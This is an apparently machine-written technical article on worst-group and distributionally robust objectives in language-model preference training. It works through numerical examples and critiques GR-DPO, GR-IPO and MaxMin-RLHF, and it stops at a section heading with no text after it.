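# Worst-Group and Distributionally Robust Objectives in Preference Optimization

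## What does average preference training optimize, and what does a worst case change?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that usually follows learning from large amounts of text. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then tune the model to make responses like the chosen ones more likely. A comparison is a record of one such choice, consisting of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could give. Training limits how far the policy can move from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy.

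Most preference training methods minimize a loss averaged over all comparisons. Each comparison counts equally, so a group of annotators influences the result in proportion to the amount of data it supplied. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, the tuned model will lean towards the group that supplied more comparisons. Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives replace the average with a maximum over groups or over altered versions of the data. The effect of this change depends on the loss used, which is based on a model of how people choose.

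### From comparisons to a loss on the margin

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Only differences in reward matter: if every response to a prompt gains five points, no probability changes.

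Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that outputs r(x, y), by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then tune the policy π to maximize

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from that of the reference policy π_ref. The parameter β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

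Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the KL-regularized objective has a known solution for any reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward quantity Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the margin:

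m = β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))],

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The margin states how strongly the policy, relative to the reference, favours the preferred response. Putting m in place of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model turns the fit into a loss on the policy itself, L(m) = −log sigmoid(m), and DPO minimizes the average of L(m) over all comparisons.

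The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, about 0.13 at a margin of 2, and about 2.13 at a margin of −2. Its slope at margin m is −(1 − sigmoid(m)), so a comparison that the policy orders wrongly has a stronger effect on the parameter update than one it orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive variant without this weighting can make the language model degenerate. The weighting comes from the slope of the logistic loss and does not make the objective robust, because each comparison still counts once in the average.

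### One answer for two groups

Suppose a single prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and one policy receives no information about who is asking. A majority of 80% prefers A nine times in ten, while the remaining 20% prefers B nine times in ten. Both groups supply comparisons in proportion to their size.

Let m now stand for the margin in favour of A, so that comparisons recording a choice of B have margin −m. Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, a group that chooses A with probability p has the average loss

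p · L(m) + (1 − p) · L(−m) = L(m) + (1 − p) · m.

Average training converges when the gradients from the comparisons cancel, which happens when the fitted preference for A, sigmoid(m), equals the share of comparisons that choose A. The majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and chooses A in 90% of them, while the minority supplies 20% and chooses A in 10%. The overall share is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which corresponds to a margin m of about 1.05. The loss is then about 0.41 for the majority, 1.24 for the minority and 0.57 on average. A policy fitted to either group alone could reduce that group's loss to 0.33, and the group's regret is how far its loss exceeds this minimum.

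The 74% is a fitted preference probability, not the rate at which the model answers A. The closed-form solution multiplies the reference policy's odds for A by exp(m/β). If the reference policy is evenly split, the tuned policy gives A 74% of the time when β = 1. At β = 0.5 the odds for A are about eight to one, and at β = 0.1 they are about 35,000 to one, so a modest lead in the data may become near-certainty in the output.

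Suppose the objective is instead to minimize the larger of the two group losses. By the formula above, the minority's loss exceeds the majority's by (0.9 − 0.1) · m, so the minority has the larger loss when the margin m is positive, the majority has the larger loss when m is negative, and the two are equal at m = 0. The solution is m = 0, a fitted preference of 50%, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. Compared with average training, the majority's loss rises by 0.29, the minority's falls by 0.55, and the average loss rises from 0.57 to 0.69.

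When groups with opposed preferences must share one answer, the worst-group objective produces indifference, not the minority's choice. The size of the minority does not matter. With a split of 99 to 1, average training would fit 89% for A, while the worst-group solution would remain at 50%. The strength of the preferences does not matter either, provided that the groups lean in opposite directions. If the minority also leaned towards A, but only six times in ten, the worst-group solution would be 60%, because the less decided group would have the higher loss and the objective would fit that group alone.

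In DPO, indifference between A and B means a margin of zero, which leaves the reference policy's odds between them unchanged. If the reference policy gave A 95% of the time, the worst-group solution would too, and the minority would gain nothing from tuning.

### More than two responses

With three or more responses, no single Bradley-Terry model can represent a mixture of groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, so average training fits a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this compromise follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against the alternatives. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO and showed how much it depends on the alternatives in the dataset. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree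 over two responses, and raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data.

A maximum over groups does not remove this dependence, since each group's loss still averages over whichever pairs its members compared.

Shirali and colleagues also object to max-min rules, which pick the response whose lowest reward across groups is highest, because comparisons reveal each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Suppose group 1 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, and group 2 gives the reverse. Adding 3 to both of group 1's rewards makes B the max-min choice, and subtracting 3 makes A the choice, although no comparison could detect either shift. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem, and they favour the plain average. The argument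 is strong against max-min over rewards but weaker against a maximum over DPO losses, because the DPO margin contains only reward differences, so the shift cancels. It remains open whether the loss is a good measure of how badly off a group is.

### Distributions, sets and radii

The maximum over groups is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the expected loss under one distribution, that of the training data. DRO minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a stated set:

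minimize over π: the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[L(m)].

The set U is the uncertainty set, also called the ambiguity set. Researchers often describe the inner maximum as the move of an imagined adversary who picks the distribution Q after seeing the policy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places the approach between the older methods of stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution, and robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and optimizes for the worst single outcome.

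Many uncertainty sets consist of all distributions within some distance, called the radius, of the training distribution. At radius zero, the set contains only the training distribution, and DRO reduces to average training. As the radius grows, the adversary can choose from more distributions, and the policy becomes more cautious.

To see the effect in the example above, suppose the adversary can change only the weights of the two groups, and let the radius be the share of weight that may move from one group to the other.

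| Radius | Worst-case weights (majority / minority) | Fitted preference for A | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 74% | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 70 / 30 | 66% | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 60 / 40 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 or more | 50 / 50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first step cuts the minority's loss by 0.23 and adds less than 0.02 to the average loss. Later steps add more to the average and cut the minority's loss by less. Beyond a radius of 0.3 nothing changes, because the two groups have equal loss at even weights and the adversary cannot raise the loss by shifting the weights further.

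One might want such a policy either for fairness to the group that does worst or as insurance against deployment to people unlike the annotators. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address the second concern in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, where they describe a model trained mainly on people who favour one completion and then deployed to people who favour another. If the policy that fits 74% were deployed where the minority makes up 70% of users, its average loss would be 0.99, against 0.69 for the indifferent policy. A policy's loss is guaranteed not to exceed its worst-case loss only if the true distribution lies in the set.

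### Where the adversary can act

The adversary can alter three main parts of a comparison dataset, and much of the difference between robust variants of DPO is in which of these parts it is allowed to change.

The adversary can change the weights of the groups but not the data within them. Changing the weights requires a record of which group each comparison came from. If the weights are unrestricted, the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, which yields the worst-group objective.

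Without group labels, the adversary can reweight individual comparisons, giving more weight to those with high loss regardless of who supplied them. In the 80/20 example, the high-loss comparisons are those in which the annotator chose B, and they make up 26% of the data. The minority supplied 18 of these 26 points, and the majority, whose members choose B one time in ten, supplied the other 8. The adversary raises the weight of both kinds together, so nearly a third of the extra weight goes to comparisons from majority annotators.

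The adversary can also flip some of the preference labels while leaving each comparison's weight and responses unchanged. Flipping a comparison with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, so the adversary gains most where the policy is most confident, whereas reweighting puts more weight on comparisons that the policy gets wrong. In the example, if the adversary can move the share of labels for A by ten points, from 74% to 64%, the robust fit is 64%.

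In a toy case with one prompt, all three adversaries push the policy towards a margin of zero. But with thousands of prompts, they use their budgets on different parts of the dataset, and the resulting policies can differ widely.

Another division, used in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), separates shifts in group proportions, in the prompts within each group and in the labels, and gives each its own radius. When the prompt and label radii are zero, the objective reduces to a group objective. With a set based on KL divergence, the adversary can only reweight comparisons in the data, while a set based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability moves and how far, lets it use nearby comparisons that are not in the data. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the choice of set, as well as its radius, determines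 which shift the policy is protected against, and warns that labels may be systematically wrong and that caution can lower average utility.

### How the worst case entered machine learning

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea of optimizing against a worst-case distribution to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Sets of distributions within an adjustable radius of the observed data came in 2013, with work by Ben-Tal and others.

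An early motive for worst-case training in machine learning was the neglect of small groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that average training can drive minority users away from a service, which shrinks their share of the next round of data and raises their losses further. Their remedy needs no group records, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. For a group with share α, a chi-square radius of (1/α − 1)² around the training distribution ensures that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's own loss. This radius is 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for one of 5%, so protecting very small unknown groups means including some distributions very unlike the training data.

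*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) trains a model against an adversary that can reweight only topics, because one free to choose any sentences would concentrate on the oddest ones, including ungrammatical ones. The method measures each topic's loss against a baseline so that inherently difficult topics don't dominate. After training on a mixture of 10% restaurant and business reviews and 90% news, the model's perplexity on reviews (a measure of prediction error, for which lower is better) was 5.5 points below that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

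Preference optimization later adopted group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Developers define the groups in advance, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them, and the worst case is the group with the highest loss. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, group DRO with early stopping raised test accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Without early stopping or other strong regularization, the gain largely vanished. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the average loss and the highest group loss are nearly equal.

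That caution applies only partly to preference data. If two groups prefer opposite responses to the same prompt and the policy cannot distinguish the groups, no policy can bring both losses to zero. If each prompt occurs only once, a large model could memorize every recorded choice, leaving little loss for the worst-group objective to reduce. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximum over groups to DPO, as GR-DPO. It also includes the group's identity in the prompt, so the policy can give opposed groups different answers.

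## How does group-robust DPO favour the worst-off group?

GR-DPO includes the annotator's group in each prompt, which removes most of the conflict over a shared answer seen in the 80/20 example. Its worst-group objective then mainly helps groups that supplied few comparisons or whose preferences are hard to learn.

### The objective and the group label

Ramesh and colleagues assume that each group has its own reward function and that the dataset records the group behind every comparison. They merge the group's name or number with the prompt and compute the margin m from this longer prompt. If L_g(π) is the average DPO loss over the comparisons of group g, GR-DPO solves

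minimize over π: the maximum over g of L_g(π).

For K groups, the same problem has a second form,

minimize over π: the maximum over α of α_1 L_1(π) + … + α_K L_K(π),

where the weights α_1 to α_K are non-negative and add up to one. The two forms agree because the maximum over α puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The second form is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the weights to raise it. It suits gradient training because the weights can change gradually, whereas the identity of the worst group may switch from one step to the next.

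Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate the general method as GRPO, which is also the acronym for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method. They suggest that developers could define groups by task or topic as well as by population. Examples include helpfulness and harmlessness, or mathematics, physics and chemistry. In those cases the prompt usually reveals the group.

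When the groups are groups of people, the effect of group-robust DPO depends heavily on whether the prompt labels the group. In the 80/20 example, a policy that sees the labels could learn to prefer A 90% of the time for the majority and 10% of the time for the minority. Each group would then reach its lowest possible loss of 0.33, and training on the average loss would produce the same policy. A policy that minimizes every group's loss also minimizes the average and the maximum, so the two objectives produce different policies only when something prevents the policy from fitting each group separately. Training may stop before the policy has fitted a small group, which contributes little to the average gradient, or the groups may have to share parameters that cannot suit all of them.

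Ramesh and colleagues prove that applying a worst-group objective at the second stage of RLHF, by tuning the policy to maximize the lowest KL-regularized reward across groups, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The closed-form solution for π* is the best policy for each prompt separately, and since each prompt contains the group, no group's result has to fall for another's to rise. Any benefit therefore has to come from applying the worst-group objective when fitting the rewards to the comparisons, as GR-DPO does. The result depends on the group label, so it does not carry over to MaxMin-RLHF, in which one policy without group labels has to serve several learned reward models.

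The label also has a practical drawback, because someone must supply the user's group when the model is in use. If a user states no group, or belongs to one absent from the training data, the objective provides no guarantee about the answer.

### How the weights change during training

Computing every group's loss over the full dataset at each step would be expensive, so the algorithm works from one comparison at a time. Let N be the total number of comparisons and N_g the number from group g. Each step has four parts:

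1. Draw a group with probability N_g/N, then a comparison at random from that group.
2. Compute the loss of the comparison, −log sigmoid(m), and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · (N/N_g) · loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the policy, multiplying the gradient of this comparison by (N/N_g) · α_g.

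Ramesh and colleagues omit the minus sign from the loss in the text accompanying the algorithm. As written, the update would take weight away from groups with high losses. Their convergence proof uses the positive loss, which is clearly the intended version.

The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. A group with 20% of the data comes up in one step out of five, and the factor makes each of those steps count five times. On average, each step therefore adds η times the group's average loss to the logarithm of its weight (before the division in part 3), whatever the group's size.

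The table shows three steps for a majority with 80% of the comparisons and a minority with 20%. The factors N/N_g are 1.25 and 5, both weights start at 0.5, and the step size η is 0.1.

| Step | Comparison drawn | Loss | Weight multiplied by | New weights (majority / minority) | Gradient multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority, margin 0 | 0.69 | exp(0.1 × 1.25 × 0.69) = 1.09 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 1.25 × 0.52 = 0.65 |
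| 2 | Majority, margin 1 | 0.31 | exp(0.1 × 1.25 × 0.31) = 1.04 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 1.25 × 0.53 = 0.66 |
| 3 | Minority, margin −1 | 1.31 | exp(0.1 × 5 × 1.31) = 1.93 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 |

If the weights stayed fixed at one half, the multiplier in the third step would be 2.5. Fixed equal weights amount to importance sampling by group size, a simpler method that weights each comparison in inverse proportion to the size of its group. It corrects for the amount of data in each group but not for how well the policy fits that group. The remaining increase, from 2.5 to 3.15, comes from the adaptive weights.

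In the third step, a single comparison from the small group raised that group's weight from 0.47 to 0.63. A few unusual comparisons can therefore move the weights a long way unless the step size is small.

Each group's weight depends on the losses it has accumulated since training began. Suppose one group's average loss stays at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4. With η = 0.1, the ratio of their weights grows to about 7.4 to one after 100 steps. If the first group's loss then drops to match the second's, the ratio stays where it is, and it falls only when the second group has the higher loss. A group with noisy annotators also accumulates weight, because part of its loss will never go away.

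### Equilibrium and convergence

Ramesh and colleagues prove two results for log-linear policies, which give a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of features and θ contains the trainable parameters. This corresponds to tuning only the final layer of a language model. They also assume that the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

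Under these conditions the DPO loss is convex in θ, and the weighted loss is linear in the group weights. A classical minimax theorem then guarantees a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy and a set of weights where no other policy lowers the weighted loss and no other weights raise it. So the worst-group policy also minimizes an ordinary weighted average of the group losses for some fixed set of weights. In the 80/20 example without group labels, those weights were 50 and 50. The algorithm is a way to find such weights when they aren't known in advance.

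The second result concerns the speed of training. The loss must be convex in θ, non-negative, bounded by a constant B_L and limited in slope by a constant B_G, and the size of θ must not exceed a constant B_θ. After T steps, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

2 · sqrt( 10 · (N/N_min) · (B_θ² B_G² + K · B_L² · ln K) / T ),

where N_min is the size of the smallest group. The bound shrinks in proportion to T to the power −1/2, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also depends on the share of the smallest group. Reducing that share from 20% to 5% quadruples N/N_min, and training then needs four times as many steps to reach the same bound.

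The appendix gives an alternative that first picks a group with equal probability and then a comparison from it. This replaces N/N_min in the bound with the number of groups, K. The smallest of K groups holds at most 1/K of the data, so the alternative bound is never worse. Ramesh and colleagues still sampled in proportion to group size because they found it the most numerically stable of the strategies they studied.

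The guarantee applies only to the average of the parameters over all training steps, whereas practitioners normally keep the last or best version. It does not cover training all layers of a language model, because the loss is then no longer convex. It also concerns only the loss on the training comparisons, so it does not rule out the overfitting that largely cancelled the gains of group DRO without strong regularization.

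### The squared-loss version

The same weights work with other losses. Ramesh and colleagues pay particular attention to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method by Azar and colleagues that addresses a weakness of DPO. Most datasets record only one choice for each pair of responses. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can push the policy towards giving the rejected response almost no probability, regardless of the penalty β. IPO sets a finite target instead. Write h for m/β, the margin before scaling by β. The IPO loss is

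(h − 1/(2β))²,

which rises again when h overshoots the target. GR-IPO minimizes the maximum over groups of this loss.

For a log-linear policy and fixed group weights, minimizing the squared loss is a weighted linear regression with an exact solution:

θ = (1/(2β)) · (SᵀWS)⁻¹ SᵀW1.

Each row of S contains the features of a preferred response minus those of the rejected response. W is a diagonal matrix that gives each comparison in group g the weight α_g/N_g, and 1 is a column of ones. The formula requires SᵀWS to be invertible, so the comparisons must vary enough to determine every parameter.

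The algorithm for this case alternates between updating the group weights, using each group's average loss over all its data, and solving the regression again. It needs no learning rate or correction for group size, since it uses whole groups rather than single comparisons. In the synthetic study below, the charts cover 100 rounds for the IPO methods and 10,000 steps for the DPO methods. A full language model has no such exact solution, so GR-IPO then uses gradient steps, as GR-DPO does.

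### The synthetic study

The first experiments use no language model. Ramesh and colleagues simulate a prompt as a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 and a response as one of eight actions, and they give two groups known reward functions. The training data consist of 300 pairs of actions with a preference for each pair. The preferred action is always the one with the higher reward, so the data contain no label noise. They test three kinds of imbalance:

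- The groups differ in size, with 20% and 80% of the data, but compare similar pairs of actions.
- The groups have equal sizes, but one compares actions that lie far apart and the other compares actions that lie close together. Close actions have similar rewards and are harder to tell apart.
- The groups differ in both respects.

The experiments compare GR-DPO and GR-IPO with plain DPO and IPO and with importance-sampled versions of both, averaging results over 20 random seeds. The two measures are the highest validation loss and the highest reward error of any group. Reward error is the difference in true reward between a group's best action and the action the trained policy ranks first.

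In all three cases, the group-robust methods had lower worst-group loss and worst-group reward error than the alternatives. Importance sampling came close to them when the groups differed only in size. When the groups differed only in difficulty, importance sampling had no effect, because it gives groups of equal size equal weights, and the group-robust methods kept their advantage. This supports the view that adaptive weights improve on importance sampling mainly by responding to difficulty.

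According to the formulas printed in the appendix, the two groups in the main experiment have the same reward for every action, because the formulas swap both the order of the features and the coefficients between groups. The same actions are therefore best for both groups, but the groups share a policy with only four parameters, and the parameter values that suit one group do not suit the other. So the experiment studies competition for shared parameters. There may be much less of this competition in a language model, which has vastly more parameters, so the result may not fully carry over.

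The appendix also includes a variant in which the groups have different rewards but identical features, so the policy cannot tell them apart. This is close to the conflict over one shared answer that the label in the prompt normally avoids. GR-DPO again had the lowest worst-group reward error when the groups differed in difficulty. GR-IPO did less well. When only the group sizes differed, it matched importance sampling exactly. When the difficulty differed, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than plain IPO but a higher reward error, so the lower loss did not mean better choices for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the higher error to overfitting.

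### The survey study

The second set of experiments uses answers from real people. GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, media, technology and religion. It records the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues used data from five countries, with 572 items for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 80% of the data and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

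They turned each question into a comparison, with the country's most popular option as the preferred response and a random other option as the rejected one. The prompt contains the country, the question and the options, and the response is a single letter. They first trained the model for one pass on the most popular answers and used the result as the reference policy. They then tuned it with either IPO or GR-IPO, using five seeds for each.

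GR-IPO had a lower test loss and a higher accuracy on the worst group, where accuracy is the share of comparisons that the tuned model orders correctly. Its losses also varied less between countries. Ramesh and colleagues present these results only in charts. The lowest-accuracy chart has axis marks at 70% and 75%, which suggests that the methods differ by a few percentage points.

A difference of that size is hard to interpret because the test sets are small. If the item counts are totals before the split, each country has between 31 and 71 test comparisons. An accuracy of 75% measured on 60 comparisons has a standard error of more than five points. Repeating the training with five seeds reduces the effect of chance in training but not this uncertainty, unless each seed also drew a new test set.

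A lower worst-group loss in the charts mostly means that the model separates the two options more sharply. It does not show that the model matches the country's opinions more closely. Both methods used β = 0.01, which puts the IPO target for h at 50, so a model that has not moved from the reference policy has a loss of 50², or 2,500. The worst-group losses in the charts lie roughly between 1,600 and 2,000, which means the models were still about 40 to 45 units short of the target on average.

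During training, GR-IPO raised the weights of the two groups, out of five, that had the lowest accuracy before preference tuning. If the group numbers follow the order of countries in the paper, these are Egypt and Japan, which have 570 and 712 items. China, which has the fewest items, was not one of them. The gain therefore appears to come from giving more weight to difficult groups, and importance sampling by size would have lowered Japan's weight. However, the survey study has no importance-sampled baseline and does not test GR-DPO, so the paper's only evidence for GR-DPO comes from synthetic experiments.

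The survey study also doesn't show how such a model behaves in ordinary use. It measures whether the model ranks one answer letter above another, without having the model write anything. A model could rank the options correctly for Egypt and still write an essay on the same question that few Egyptians would agree with.

The labels are another limitation. Ramesh and colleagues say they aim to align the model with each country's full distribution of answers, but the training data keep only the most popular answer. If 55% of a country's respondents answer yes and 45% answer no, the comparison records yes as the preferred response, exactly as it would if 95% had answered yes. A model that gives yes a probability of 99% would have perfect accuracy on this question, even though that probability is 44 points above the share of respondents who chose yes.

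*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) measures this distance directly on the same data, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's distribution of answers and a population's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The paper also reports results separately for questions on which the leading answer has at most 60% support, where a label based on that answer loses the most information.

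GR-IPO protects countries that do badly under average training, but its label is each country's most popular answer, so people who prefer other answers have no influence. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO also often skews towards the majority opinion within a group, and proposes predicting which belief a person holds and then conditioning the answer on it. National shares cannot show how large this problem is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers need individual respondents' answers to test whether success at the national level also holds for the people within a country.

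### Later tests and extensions

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage over standard training when the groups have similar amounts of data and similar difficulty. They also note that it can lower average performance, and include a parameter that trades worst-group loss against average loss.

The closest thing to an independent test comes from Jian and Yang, who evaluated a group-only version of their method that has GR-DPO as a special case. They used texts from an emotion-labelled dataset, determined the preferred responses with constructed reward functions, and formed six groups with a clustering algorithm. They then compared DPO with the group-only version on two small models, using both test data similar to the training data and test data changed in several ways. The table shows the worst group's accuracy in percent.

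| Test data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B, group-only | LLaMA-3.2-1B, DPO | LLaMA-3.2-1B, group-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 77.78 | 77.27 | 86.19 | 87.02 |
| Different group proportions | 76.15 | 76.76 | 83.44 | 83.39 |
| Reworded prompts | 76.98 | 78.28 | 85.43 | 85.86 |
| Different preferences | 78.16 | 79.24 | 81.42 | 81.22 |
| All three changes | 76.40 | 76.11 | 82.61 | 82.90 |

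The group-only version did better than DPO in six of the ten comparisons and worse in four, with changes from −0.5 to +1.3 points and an average of about +0.3. Group weights address test data that differ only in their group proportions, but even in that test they improved the smaller model by 0.6 points. Training the same model against small disturbances of the prompt raised its worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points in that test.

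These results do not contradict the survey study, because groups produced by a clustering algorithm may differ little in difficulty or preferences. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit in that case.

In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied group-robust DPO to questions about European financial regulation. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 comparisons and tested it on 100 new questions, with three other language models scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The average score rose by 0.088 points with group-robust DPO and by 0.113 with DPO. On whether the answers cited the right legal provisions, both methods scored 0.229, below the untuned model's 0.245. The main text does not define the groups, and the results include no per-group scores, so the experiment measures only average quality. The results are consistent with group-robust DPO being slightly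 worse than DPO on average, or with no difference between them.

*FairPO* (2025) applies the group weighting to multi-label classification, in which a system assigns several labels to one item. The survey study trained on preferences from identified groups of people, but none of these three papers does.

*RLHF* (2025), a review of alignment methods, gives a larger figure, crediting GR-DPO with narrowing the gap in loss between the best and worst demographic groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate, on a benchmark it calls Open-Opinions. Neither the benchmark nor the figure appears in the conference paper by Ramesh and colleagues or in its appendix, and their survey experiment did not measure win rates.

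## What if annotators' groups are not recorded?

GR-DPO can protect a group only if the dataset records which group made each comparison. If it records only the annotator, developers can try to infer the groups from the choices, because annotators with the same preferences tend to choose alike. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model cannot serve groups with different preferences. They instead sort annotators into clusters, fit a reward model to each, and train one policy to raise the lowest cluster reward.

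### What a single reward model misses

Suppose group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons. With unlimited data, a single reward model fits the share-weighted average of the groups' preference probabilities, which is 74% in the 80/20 example. Chakraborty and colleagues use total variation distance to measure how much two groups differ. For one pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A. The groups in the example choose A with probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the distance is 0.8.

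Their first result concerns the parameters of a linear reward model, which multiplies a list of features of each response by a list of parameters φ. If no feature list is longer than D (as a vector), the parameters φ* fitted to everyone differ from the parameters φ_u that suit group u by

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D).

With two groups, ε is the distance between them. With more groups, ε is the amount by which group u lies further from some group j than any other group does, so the result applies only to the most distinctive group. In the proof, "minority" refers to this group, although the definition does not require it to be small.

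In the example, ε(1 − η(u)) is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority, which are the distances from 74% to 10% and to 90%. The factor 4D makes the bound loose. If the margin is the only parameter and D is 1, the bound for the minority is 0.16, but the distance between the fitted margin of 1.05 and the minority's own margin of −2.20 is 3.25.

The second result concerns the policy. The alignment gap of group u is the highest KL-regularized reward that any policy could earn from the group, minus what the policy trained on the single reward model earns. Chakraborty and colleagues state that

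gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − η(u)) / (β² D²),

where C is a positive constant that depends on the features and on how small the policy's probabilities can be. The last step of the proof inserts the first result into a squared distance without squaring it. At the very least ε(1 − η(u)) should therefore appear squared, which makes the bound weaker.

The conclusion still holds despite the error. The closed-form solution for the optimal policy implies that the gap is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_u), where π is the trained policy and π_u is the best policy for group u, so the gap is positive whenever the two policies differ. With β = 1 and an evenly split reference policy, the 74% policy has a gap of 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority.

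The same formula shows that no single policy can close the gap for both groups when they want different things. An indifferent policy leaves a gap of 0.51 for each group. The impossibility result therefore also applies to MaxMin-RLHF, which produces a single policy. The max-min rule changes only how the gap is divided between the groups.

### Sorting annotators into clusters

The clustering uses expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for data with a hidden variable, which here is each annotator's cluster. Developers choose the number of clusters and start with one reward model for each. Every round then has two steps:

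1. For each annotator and each reward model, multiply the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the model gives to all of the annotator's choices. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

The rounds continue until the assignments stop changing. Suppose four annotators each compare a short answer with a detailed one on five prompts. For simplicity, each reward model has one parameter, how much higher it scores short answers than detailed ones, so it gives the same probability of choosing "short" on every prompt. The two starting models put this probability at 60% and 20%.

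| Annotator | Chose the short answer | Product under model 1 (60%) | Product under model 2 (20%) | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 5 | 0.078 | 0.0003 | Model 1 |
| Ben | 4 of 5 | 0.052 | 0.0013 | Model 1 |
| Chloe | 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.020 | Model 1 |
| Dev | 1 of 5 | 0.015 | 0.082 | Model 2 |

The annotators assigned to model 1 chose the short answer 11 times out of 15, so the refitted model gives that answer a probability of 73%, a reward lead of 1.01. Model 2 stays at 20%, a lead of −1.39. In the next round, the probabilities of Chloe's choices multiply to 0.010 under model 1 and 0.020 under model 2, so she moves to Dev's cluster. Refitting then gives 90% for model 1 and 30% for model 2, and nobody moves again.

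The procedure needs several choices from each annotator. If the dataset does not record who made each comparison, the procedure must sort each comparison separately. In the 80/20 example, one cluster would take all the choices of A and the other all the choices of B. The clusters would hold 74% and 26% of the data, and neither would match a real group, because each would mix choices from both groups.

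### Training on the lowest reward

Given K reward models, the policy step solves

maximize over π: the minimum over u of E_π[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each iteration, the method estimates the current policy's expected reward under every reward model and picks the model with the lowest estimate. It then updates the policy on that model's reward alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update therefore depends only on the cluster that is currently worst off, whereas GR-DPO shifts weight between groups gradually.

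This step compares rewards across clusters, so it faces the same objection that Shirali and colleagues raise against max-min rules. An arbitrary constant added to a cluster's rewards can determine which cluster counts as worst off.

### The experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

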